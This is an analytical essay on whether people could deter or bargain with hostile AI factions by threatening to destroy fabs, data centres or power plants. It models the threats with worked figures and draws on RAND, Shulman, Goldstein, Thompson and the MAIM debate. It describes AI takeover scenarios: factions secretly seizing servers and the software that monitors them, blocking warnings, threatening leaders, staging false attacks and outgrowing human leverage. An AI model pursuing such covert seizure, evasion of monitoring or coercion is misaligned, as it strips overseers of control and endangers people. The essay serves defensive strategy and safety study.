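The Texas freeze that stopped Samsung's fab also cut power to more than 4.5 million homes, some of them for days. About half the state's residents had trouble getting clean water, partly because treatment plants had no power. State health officials counted 246 deaths from the storm, most of them from the cold. Many of these people died in homes they could not heat, though the weather would have killed some of them even without the blackouts.

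The drone attack on Vladimir did similar damage on a smaller scale, hitting electrical substations and cutting off power, heating and water in parts of the city. By Sunday morning, crews had restored the heating, the water and about 80 per cent of the electricity. Yandex may need up to six months to replace its damaged equipment, according to a source quoted in the Russian press and cited by Infobae.

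Destroying one power plant on a large grid might not cause a serious shortage, because other plants can replace its output, but then the faction wouldn't lose much either. The holder can't limit a shortage to one customer by destroying a plant, so any threat big enough to worry the faction also endangers the people making the threat.

Mara's water pump shows what this does to credibility. As before, suppose that the harm avoided by wrecking a power plant is 50 and reprisals would add a loss of 15. The plant supplies a city and a faction's data centre. Its full output would be worth 100 to the city, and the city loses in proportion to its share. The holder wrecks the plant only if

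50 > 100 × (the city's share) + 15,

so the city's share has to be below 35 per cent. On these figures, the threat is empty unless the data centre takes more than 65 per cent of the plant's output, and few plants on a public grid have a customer like that.

This calculation assumes that the faction would go on supplying the city after capturing the plant. If people expect it to cut them off, they would lose nothing more by destroying the plant, and the threat passes the test whatever the shares are. So a faction can do much to weaken the threat by convincing people that it will keep the hospitals running.

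The main exceptions are power plants that serve only one data centre. Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines beside its first large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, because the local grid could not supply enough electricity soon enough. Such a plant supplies almost no electricity to the city, so destroying it would not cut off power to homes.

A threat to destroy only the data centre's generators would be more believable but also weaker. The chips would survive, and the faction could use them again once it found another source of power, so it would mainly lose time unless new generators were very hard to get. If the site were also connected to the public grid, the faction could draw power from that, and people would have to cut off their neighbours' electricity to stop it. Sparing the chips would also benefit the holder, who could use them if she got the site back.

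A holder who still controls the grid may be able to cut off a site's power instead of destroying it. In Austin, the utility asked the fabs to stop so that it could keep power for others. Cutting off a single customer is a form of disabling that the holder could reverse the same afternoon, so the holder would lose much less by going through with it than by ruining a plant. But this works only while the holder controls the supply, because a faction that captured the grid could reconnect itself.

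### How the three compare

The figures below describe past damage to ordinary owners and are best read as a guide to the order of magnitude. The power plant figures are the weakest, because the Dnieper station was a huge dam rebuilt after a war and the Texas deaths came from a storm that disabled many plants at once.

| | Fab | Data centre | Power plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon a faction would feel the loss | Weeks to years, as new chips fail to arrive | Hours | Hours or days, if the grid has no spare power |
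| How long replacement takes | 97 days after a small fire (Renesas); over three years for a new plant in Arizona | Up to six months estimated for Yandex (Infobae); unfinished after six months in the Gulf (Hindustan Times) | More than three years for the Dnieper station after the Germans left |
| What substitutes exist | Two-thirds of products at Renesas (Renesas); very few for the most advanced chips | Most AWS customers resumed work elsewhere (Tom's Hardware) | Many on a large grid; few for an isolated site |
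| What people would lose | Future chips; 23.9 billion yen in the Renesas fire (Evertiq) | Banking, transport and some data; at least $50 billion per gigawatt of AI capacity (Hindustan Times) | Heat, water and hospital care; 246 deaths in the Texas freeze |

No asset does well on every criterion. A faction depends most on power plants from one hour to the next, but people need them just as urgently. A data centre that serves only the faction is the easiest for people to give up. Losing it would affect the faction immediately, but the faction could move its work elsewhere if it had spare capacity.

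Advanced fabs have the fewest substitutes, and closing one would not leave people without heat that night, so a government might be more willing to wreck a fab than a power station. But the loss would be felt slowly, so a faction that expects to win control of everything else within a month has little reason to give in to save chips that would arrive next year.

The three also depend on one another. A faction that loses a data centre can fill a new one with new chips, as long as fabs are making them. If the fabs have gone too, it permanently loses the capacity of each data centre destroyed. People who hold the only advanced fabs can therefore make a threat to a data centre more serious without doing anything to the data centre. Similarly, losing a fab matters less to a faction that has plenty of working chips and no fear of losing them, because it can take its time rebuilding.

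### Measures against an AI that has already spread

If a hostile AI system had copies all over the world, people might want something more drastic than a threat to a single site. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the American research organization RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three such measures. He chose measures that the United States could in theory take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. The first was to damage electronics over wide areas with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space. The others were to shut down the internet and to release specialized AI programs that would compete with the hostile system for computers or delete it.

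Vermeer concluded that existing tools were unlikely to be reliable or effective. Nobody can be sure how much equipment the pulses would disable, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Shutting down the internet completely would be very hard. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to remove it without using the internet. He thought the specialized programs were somewhat more promising, but they don't exist yet, and if people made them powerful enough to defeat the AI, they might lose control of those programs as well.

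Both the pulses and an internet shutdown would severely harm people by disrupting services they need to live and to organize a response. Vermeer argues that a pulse attack would make sense only if it hurt the AI's ability to reach its goals more than it hurt people's ability to survive. An AI with protected machines or stored backups might recover first. Vermeer's test is harder to meet than the one Mara faces over her pump, because she only has to compare her own losses with and without it, while people here also have to come out of the damage better able to fight than their opponent.

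Vermeer's pessimism doesn't apply directly to destruction threats. He asked whether people could stop or eradicate an AI that had already spread, whereas a threat only has to make the AI prefer a deal. He also assumed the AI could survive and function without human maintainers, which would leave people with less to bargain with than if factions still needed infrastructure that people control. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI, though he thought these would probably be critical parts of any overall strategy.

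Vermeer's advice on planning applies here. He found that measures one country takes alone in a crisis are risky and probably insufficient, while governments that had coordinated beforehand could respond locally and do less damage. In the 1950s, British and American planners had years to prepare for the loss of the Middle Eastern oilfields, but still could not agree on who would carry out the demolitions. Governments facing an AI system that had spread to many countries might have only days.

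## Whether the threat could win terms from rival AI factions

An AI faction that wanted a fab would face the same choice as Tom does over the coffee cart. People could still ask at most c + p(V − W) of it, or about 51 with the numbers in the main example. But an AI faction could lower p and c in ways that Tom can't, and once there are two factions, one may want the fab destroyed.

### How one faction could weaken the threat

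An army has to cross a border or a sea to reach a fab, and somebody usually sees it coming. An AI faction might already be inside the computer systems that warn the staff of an attack and carry the order to destroy the site. If it blocked the warning or the order, t (the chance that the staff act in time) would fall towards zero, even if all of them were loyal. The faction could also use persuasion, bribes or threats to lower w (the chance that the holder gives the order). And c could be small, because the faction would risk copies of software rather than soldiers.

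By 2026, AI agents had broken into the computer systems of real organizations, and AI systems had out-argued skilled people in experiments. Taking a fab from a government that is watching for the attempt is much harder, so the figures below are guesses about more capable systems.

| Change | p | c | Ceiling on T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 0.512 | 10 | about 51 |
| Fewer warnings and orders get through (t = 0.4) | 0.256 | 10 | about 30 |
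| The holder is also less willing (w = 0.4) | 0.128 | 10 | about 20 |
| The faction also loses less by attacking | 0.128 | 2 | about 12 |

Persuasion may be the least certain of these. Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, discussed an AI takeover with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He thought AI systems could negotiate far better than the best human politicians, partly because they might have stolen a lot of private information about the people they were dealing with. But when Patel suggested that AI propaganda could destroy a country's morale, Shulman answered that people strongly resist persuasion, and that it would be one tool among several.

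A faction's spying could even help a government that really would destroy the fab, because the faction would find the same threat in the government's private messages. This works as long as the messages don't reveal how to stop the staff from carrying it out. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI competitor*, a forum post, considers a rogue AI that has hacked people's devices and recommends secure communications, so that the AI has to guess at their plans. That is good advice for a government that is bluffing.

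One of Shulman's scenarios is worse for the holder than anything in the table. The AI systems secretly take control of the servers they run on and the software meant to monitor them. Giant data centres are few and easy to find, so the systems have a reason to stay unnoticed while people go on building computers and robots for them. A threat to destroy a site works only if its staff can detect a seizure, and here they would not see one, even if they were willing to carry out the threat.

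### Threats in return

When the Japanese threatened to kill the Dutchmen at Balikpapan, the officer who ordered the demolition was about to send his men away. An AI faction might be better able to threaten the person making the decision. Shulman told Patel that AI systems with enough access to computers could know where individual leaders were, and might convince a leader that he would die that day unless he cooperated. A leader who would accept a large loss to his country to stop the faction may not accept his own death.

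Shulman also asked whether people would still be willing to destroy the server farms if the AI systems had a biological weapon able to kill most of humanity. Patel objected that a government should prefer even terrible losses to losing power for good. Shulman replied that the choice would be between certain death now and promises that might be true.

If people think they have a 40 per cent chance of surviving if they give in to the faction, and 10 per cent if they wreck its data centres and it retaliates, they will give in. If they think giving in leaves them only a 5 per cent chance, they will wreck the data centres. The faction's threat therefore depends, as much as people's does, on assuring the other side that it will fare better by giving in. Shulman suggested that the AI systems could provide some of this assurance by visibly protecting those who surrendered.

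If a rival faction threatens the leaders of the side holding the infrastructure, they can let someone else give the order to destroy it, as France did with the officers of its fleet. The faction then has to find and intimidate that person instead. An automatic trigger doesn't depend on a person who could be intimidated, but it can misfire, and a rival faction could set it off on purpose.

People and AI systems might also find it hard to stop once the destruction had begun. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, points out that armies often spare farms and homes, partly in the hope that the enemy will spare theirs. AI systems may have no homes or civilians to protect, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. In his example, two sides each choose between limited and total war. Each gets a payoff of 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose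 total war. If only one chooses limited war, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3.

On these figures, each side does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. Enemies who share customs can often be that confident in each other. People and an AI faction would have no past wars to go by, so the faction might take the loss of one data centre as the start of a campaign to destroy them all. Goldstein mentions that the physicist Leo Szilard suggested in 1955 that enemies publish lists of the retaliation each attack would bring. A list might match each human city with a cluster of computers. This would make a threat to destroy infrastructure more precise, but people would be listing their own cities as targets.

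### Many holders, any of whom might sell

Many companies and governments own data centres and power plants, so a faction could make each of them a separate offer, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that one government controls the fab. Shulman thought that AI systems might approach countries behind in the technology, such as North Korea, and promise them advanced AI in return for server farms and workers to build robots. Patel hoped that no government would be stupid enough to accept. Shulman replied that each government would know another might accept if it refused.

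If a faction needs only one data centre, and each of ten owners independently has a 0.9 chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Competition also reduces the concessions owners can get. Suppose the faction would concede up to 51 for a working site, and each owner would accept anything above 15. Ten owners acting together could ask for nearly 51, but ten who undercut each other will end up close to 15.

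The owners have more leverage when the faction needs something from every one of them. Even if it has found a willing data centre, a country that is the only maker of advanced chips can still withhold them. The threat would therefore be most effective coming from whoever controls the part of the supply chain with the fewest substitutes, which at present is probably the fabs and their suppliers.

A faction could also intimidate many owners even if it could punish only a few of them. Goldstein cites Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who holds off a mob of twenty because the mob can't coordinate a rush. He uses it to argue that people could benefit if AI systems found it hard to act together, but human owners could just as easily be in the mob's position. If the faction could punish six owners, anyone who defied it alone would be certain to be punished, while each of twenty owners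 who defied it together would face a 30 per cent chance.

Shulman compared this situation to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire. Most of the soldiers who overthrew the empire were local people with grievances against it, and the Spaniards gradually subjugated these allies too. A human government that helped an AI faction against its neighbours could expect similar treatment if the faction stopped needing it.

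### A rival that wants the site destroyed

An AI faction may prefer to see a fab wrecked than captured by a rival. Suppose that factions A and B are rivals, and B wants a fab that people hold. A loses nothing if people keep the fab, 20 if someone wrecks it, perhaps because A buys some of its chips, and 60 if B captures it intact. Once B has attacked, wrecking the fab rather than letting B capture it saves A 40.

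People might therefore win terms from A by threatening B. Suppose B would give up 30 by leaving the fab alone, c is 10 and V − W is 80. B then attacks if p is below 0.25 and stays away if it is higher. If p is 0.2, B attacks and A loses 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52 on average. If p is 0.3, B stays away and A loses nothing. A should therefore be willing to give up almost 52 to raise p from 0.2 to 0.3. It could offer people secure communications, guards for the site or a promise of supplies afterwards.

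A's help is worth most when B is close to being deterred. If B would attack anyway, raising p from 0.2 to 0.3 would save A only 4.

But A might not wait for B. It could attack the fab, or trick people into destroying it by making them think that B was attacking. Either way it would lose 20 for certain. If A thinks that B will attack with probability a, its average loss from waiting is a × (60 − 40p), so it prefers to have the fab wrecked now if that is more than 20. Britain made a similar choice at Mers-el-Kébir when it attacked the French fleet rather than rely on France to sink it.

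| p | A's average loss if B attacks | A prefers an immediate wreck if it thinks B's chance of attacking is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 28 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 20 | never |

A reliable threat makes an AI faction less tempted to destroy the site first, because the faction can count on people to destroy it if a rival tries to capture it. This benefit disappears if people make the threat reliable by acting on the slightest alarm, since that also makes the alarm easier to fake.

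People could reduce the temptation by choosing a site that A also needs. If A lost 50 from the wreck instead of 20, at p = 0.5 it would prefer an immediate wreck only if it thought B was more than 91 per cent likely to attack. It would still want B to stay away, because it would lose 58 on average if B attacked at p = 0.2. A fab that supplies both factions is therefore a better site to threaten than a data centre that only B uses.

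People might also threaten to hand the fab to A if B attacks. Suppose B would end up with −20 if A got the fab, compared with 20 if B captured a wreck. If people could hand over the fab as reliably as they could destroy it, the most they could ask of B would rise from about 51 to 10 + 0.512 × 120, or about 71. Carrying out the threat would also leave the fab working, though under A's control. But A would then gain from a false alarm, which would give it an incentive to cause one.

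Rivalry can protect people even without a threat. Shulman noted that when a lion fights a neighbour, it may get hurt while the other lions nearby do not. Likewise, if B uses its strength to seize a fab, it may become vulnerable to A, which raises c. All of this depends on A and B remaining rivals. If they agree to take the fab together and share the chips, people face one stronger faction. Goldstein suggests building AI systems with many different designs, so that they think differently and find it harder to coordinate.

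### Knowing who attacked

RAND has tested how officials might respond when they don't know who is attacking. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise with 50 participants in all, including current and former American officials. They played the president's senior national security advisers after a cyberattack had disrupted power, water and vehicles across the country and killed 26 people in Los Angeles.

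The participants wanted very different responses depending on who was to blame. If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks quickly. They could hardly do both, and in each run they had to choose among responses before they knew who was responsible. The organizers did not tell them until the second half, set a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack.

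A government that threatens to wreck a fab if anyone tries to seize it doesn't need to know who might attack. The threat is similar in this way to what the participants called no-regret measures, such as defending critical infrastructure, which make sense whoever the attacker is. But a faction that wants the fab destroyed could stage an attack to set off the threat. Suppose that in a given year faction B has a 0.1 chance of attacking, faction A has a 0.3 chance of staging an attack that looks the same, and the two never happen together. If the alarm goes off, the chance that B is really attacking is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), or one in four. In the other three cases out of four, a government that carried out its threat would be destroying the fab in response to a staged attack, as A intended.

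Knowing the attacker matters even more once people have made a deal. If B has made concessions in return for the fab's safety and A stages an attack, people may destroy the fab anyway. B would then have no reason to make concessions again, and A could use this tactic to break up any agreement between people and its rivals. A trigger that depends on something physical, such as armed robots at the gate, is harder to fake than one that depends on a report from a computer, but it leaves less time to act.

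The AI agents in RAND's exercise never communicated, and participants wanted to learn more about their motives so they could try to talk to them. A threat can't win terms from a faction that won't answer or that nobody can identify. Some participants also warned that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so a government might not be able to tell whether a message came from the faction, its rival or the government's own staff. According to Smith and colleagues, participants in all four runs thought a confidential channel to China for discussing rogue AI would help if the two governments set it up before a crisis.

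### Why a faction might not trust people

A faction that accepts people's terms has to believe that they won't destroy the site anyway. They might do so out of fear, because a new government reverses the policy or because one owner out of many breaks ranks. Let r be the chance that people wreck the site even though the faction has kept its side of the bargain. The faction then gets V − r(V − W) − T on average if it accepts, and the condition for a deal becomes

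**T ≤ c + (p − r)(V − W).**

With p at 0.512 and r at 0.2, the ceiling falls from about 51 to about 35. If r is as high as p, the threat adds nothing, because the faction is in the same danger whether or not it concedes. A hair trigger that raises both by the same amount therefore doesn't win people better terms. Becoming more restrained, which lowers r, helps them as much as becoming more determined, which raises p.

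*Non-technical strategies* proposes giving several people remote switches that can shut down an AI company's computers, so that any of them could threaten a shutdown if the company ignored safety. In a hypothetical version for a data centre that a faction wants, each person with a switch has a 0.3 chance of using it successfully if the faction tries to seize the site, and a 0.05 chance of using it without good cause.

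| People with a switch | p | r | Ceiling on T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | about 30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.23 | about 58 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.40 | about 56 |
| 40 | nearly 1 | 0.87 | about 20 |

A few extra switches make the threat much stronger, but with forty, the faction can expect a shutdown whatever it does. The table assumes that the forty switch holders decide independently and that a shutdown does as much lasting damage as destruction. A faction that could restart the computers would concede less.

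People are often least likely to spare the sites they can most credibly threaten to destroy. They would lose little by wrecking a data centre that serves only the faction, so the faction will believe the threat but may doubt that they would spare the site if it met their terms. The faction will trust a promise to spare a power station that also heats a city, but it will doubt that people would destroy the station in the first place. Paying in instalments could help with the data centre, because people would lose the remaining payments if they destroyed it. This works only while those payments are worth more to them than getting rid of the faction's computers.

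### When people's leverage runs out

People have the opposite worry, that the faction will keep its promises only while it needs their infrastructure. Suppose it starts building its own plants. When these can supply half of what it needs, losing the human site hurts it half as much, so V − W falls from 80 to 40. The last column shows the ceiling if the faction has also become strong enough to halve both p and c.

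| Share of its needs the faction can supply | V − W | Ceiling with p = 0.512 and c = 10 | Ceiling with p = 0.256 and c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | about 51 | about 25 |
| A quarter | 60 | about 41 | about 20 |
| Half | 40 | about 30 | about 15 |
| Three quarters | 20 | about 20 | about 10 |
| All | 0 | 10 | 5 |

If all these figures are yearly, and the faction has promised people a share of the electricity worth 30 a year to it, it can bear the consequences of breaking that promise soon after it supplies half of its own needs. People who expect this to take five years should value the promise as five years of electricity, even if the agreement is meant to be permanent.

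Goldstein considers such shifts of power one of the main ways people and AI systems could end up at war. If one side is growing stronger, the other has a reason to fight while it still can, and the growing side may attack first because it expects this. Suppose a faction would do people 50 units of harm once it no longer depended on the fab, and people could prevent this by wrecking the fab this year at a loss of 30. Next year, wrecking it would no longer help. People do better by wrecking it now, even if the faction has given them everything it owes. So r rises as people's leverage is about to run out, which gives the faction less reason to trust them.

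The speed at which power shifts also matters. Goldstein cites an argument by Fearon that rational rivals may still avoid war if power shifts gradually, because they can keep adjusting the bargain. People could accept a little less each year as the faction's plants grew. A sudden jump leaves no time for this, and Goldstein expects AI abilities to improve in jumps. One such jump would be a technology Shulman described, a compact set of machines that could rebuild an industrial civilization by itself. A faction that had these machines in a remote place could survive the loss of everything else. Shulman called this "a very extreme technological demand", since making chips now takes an enormous chain of suppliers.

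People could ask the faction to limit how much it builds for itself. If it never supplied more than a quarter of its own needs, the ceiling would stay at about 41. But the limit would be a large concession, and it would count toward the ceiling along with everything else people wanted. Goldstein finds a similar difficulty with off switches, because an AI system that agrees to one is weaker in every later dispute. People would also need to check that the faction wasn't building in secret.

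People would be safer asking for things that the faction can't easily take back. Unlike a promise of protection, a new medicine or a better power plant design keeps its value after the fab has stopped mattering, though people would have to check that it was safe to use. They might do best to use their leverage early to get whatever makes them less dependent on the faction's goodwill.

Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems about as powerful as humanity. He thinks that if AI systems were far stronger, they would lose so little by fighting that bargaining models would no longer apply. Every ceiling in the table would then be near zero.

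### Refusing to work instead of wrecking the plant

A fab also needs people to run it, at least until machines can do the work. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that even an AI far stronger than humanity might trade with people, because it can't steal what they haven't made yet. If they produce only enough to live on, there is little to take, so the AI has to pay them in advance if it wants more.

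In Thompson's model, the AI pays people in advance if it is patient enough to wait for the goods. Suppose that buying their output is worth 50 to the AI and finding another source is worth 20. It then pays if it values a later gain at least 40 per cent (20/50) as much as an immediate one. If the other source improves to 45, the threshold rises to 90 per cent, so this leverage also fades as the AI becomes able to supply itself. Thompson accepts that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to take anything from people, but it could still harm them in pursuing its own goals, and they might then have to bribe it to stop.

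Refusing to work has a clear advantage over destroying a fab, since nobody has to carry out an order in the last minutes before a seizure. Workers can also return if the AI accepts their terms. However, Thompson models humanity as a single player, while an AI could hire, frighten or replace workers one at a time. He says an AI that enslaved people would still have reason to keep them healthy and productive. That is a reason to expect them to survive, but they would be much worse off than under negotiated terms.

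Thompson expects AI systems to be patient, because backups let them last indefinitely. A patient faction cares more about what people will produce later, which strengthens a threat to withhold skills. But it can wait for repairs, which weakens a threat to destroy infrastructure. Against such a faction, people may therefore do better to withhold their skills than to threaten damage that it can repair.

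Thompson also considers several powerful AI systems, each controlling its own area. People can move, so a system that takes everything will drive them to a rival. Suppose taking everything yields 100 in the first year and 10 in each later year, while taking a moderate share yields 40 every year. The system takes the moderate share if it values next year's gains at two-thirds or more of this year's. Engineers could use this rivalry to get better terms, but they can't take a fab across a border. They would also need somewhere to go, and Thompson notes that the systems might collude.

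In his model of weaker AI systems, which governments can still punish, a penalty has to pass the same test as Mara's threat to wreck the water pump.

### Threats between governments to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a related threat between governments, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one country came close to building an AI that could give it lasting dominance, its rivals could threaten to sabotage the project. They compare this to nuclear deterrence and say they are describing a situation that may soon exist rather than calling for attacks.

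A government that wrecked a rival's data centre would lose nothing of its own except through retaliation, so w should be higher than when a government threatens its own fab. The target is also a state, with leaders and cities to protect, so it may have more to fear from escalation than an AI faction would.

Critics doubt that MAIM would work. *Refining MAIM*, by MIRI, an American research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues that governments could not define or monitor the point at which a project became unacceptable, and that sabotage might not stop it. Arnold (2025) also thinks, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, that countries would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. A threat to wreck a fab if someone seizes it suffers less from this problem, because a forced entry is easier to recognize than progress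 in a research project, unless AI systems take control without anyone noticing.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that sabotage threats require security at an AI project to be good enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing the technology, but poor enough for rival governments to see the work and damage it. The owner of a fab similarly needs it to be hard for a faction to take over but easy for the staff to disable. The paper also asks whether governments could sabotage a project repeatedly, which matters just as much against a faction that can repair or rebuild.

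*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM would work only if the important players already believed in it, and that there is always someone who hasn't heard of it. An AI faction might know about a public threat from human records. It is harder to predict whether the faction would change its behavior, particularly if it cares about its goals and not about the survival of any one copy. For this reason, Shulman thought the prospect of mutual destruction might deter AI systems much less than it deters people.

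AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies to critics that the race to build such powerful AI creates the tension between states, so the danger of conflict would exist without MAIM. People facing a hostile faction could argue similarly. The threat may be unreliable, but they would have to compare it with their other options, and they might have few if they had already lost control of the AI systems.

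None of these works proposes that people threaten to destroy their own fabs, data centres or power plants to win terms from AI factions, though someone may have proposed it elsewhere. Shulman comes close when he asks whether people would still destroy the server farms, but his point is that AI systems could make them hesitate. *Non-technical strategies* suggests using shutdown switches as leverage, but over AI companies and governments that still control their systems.
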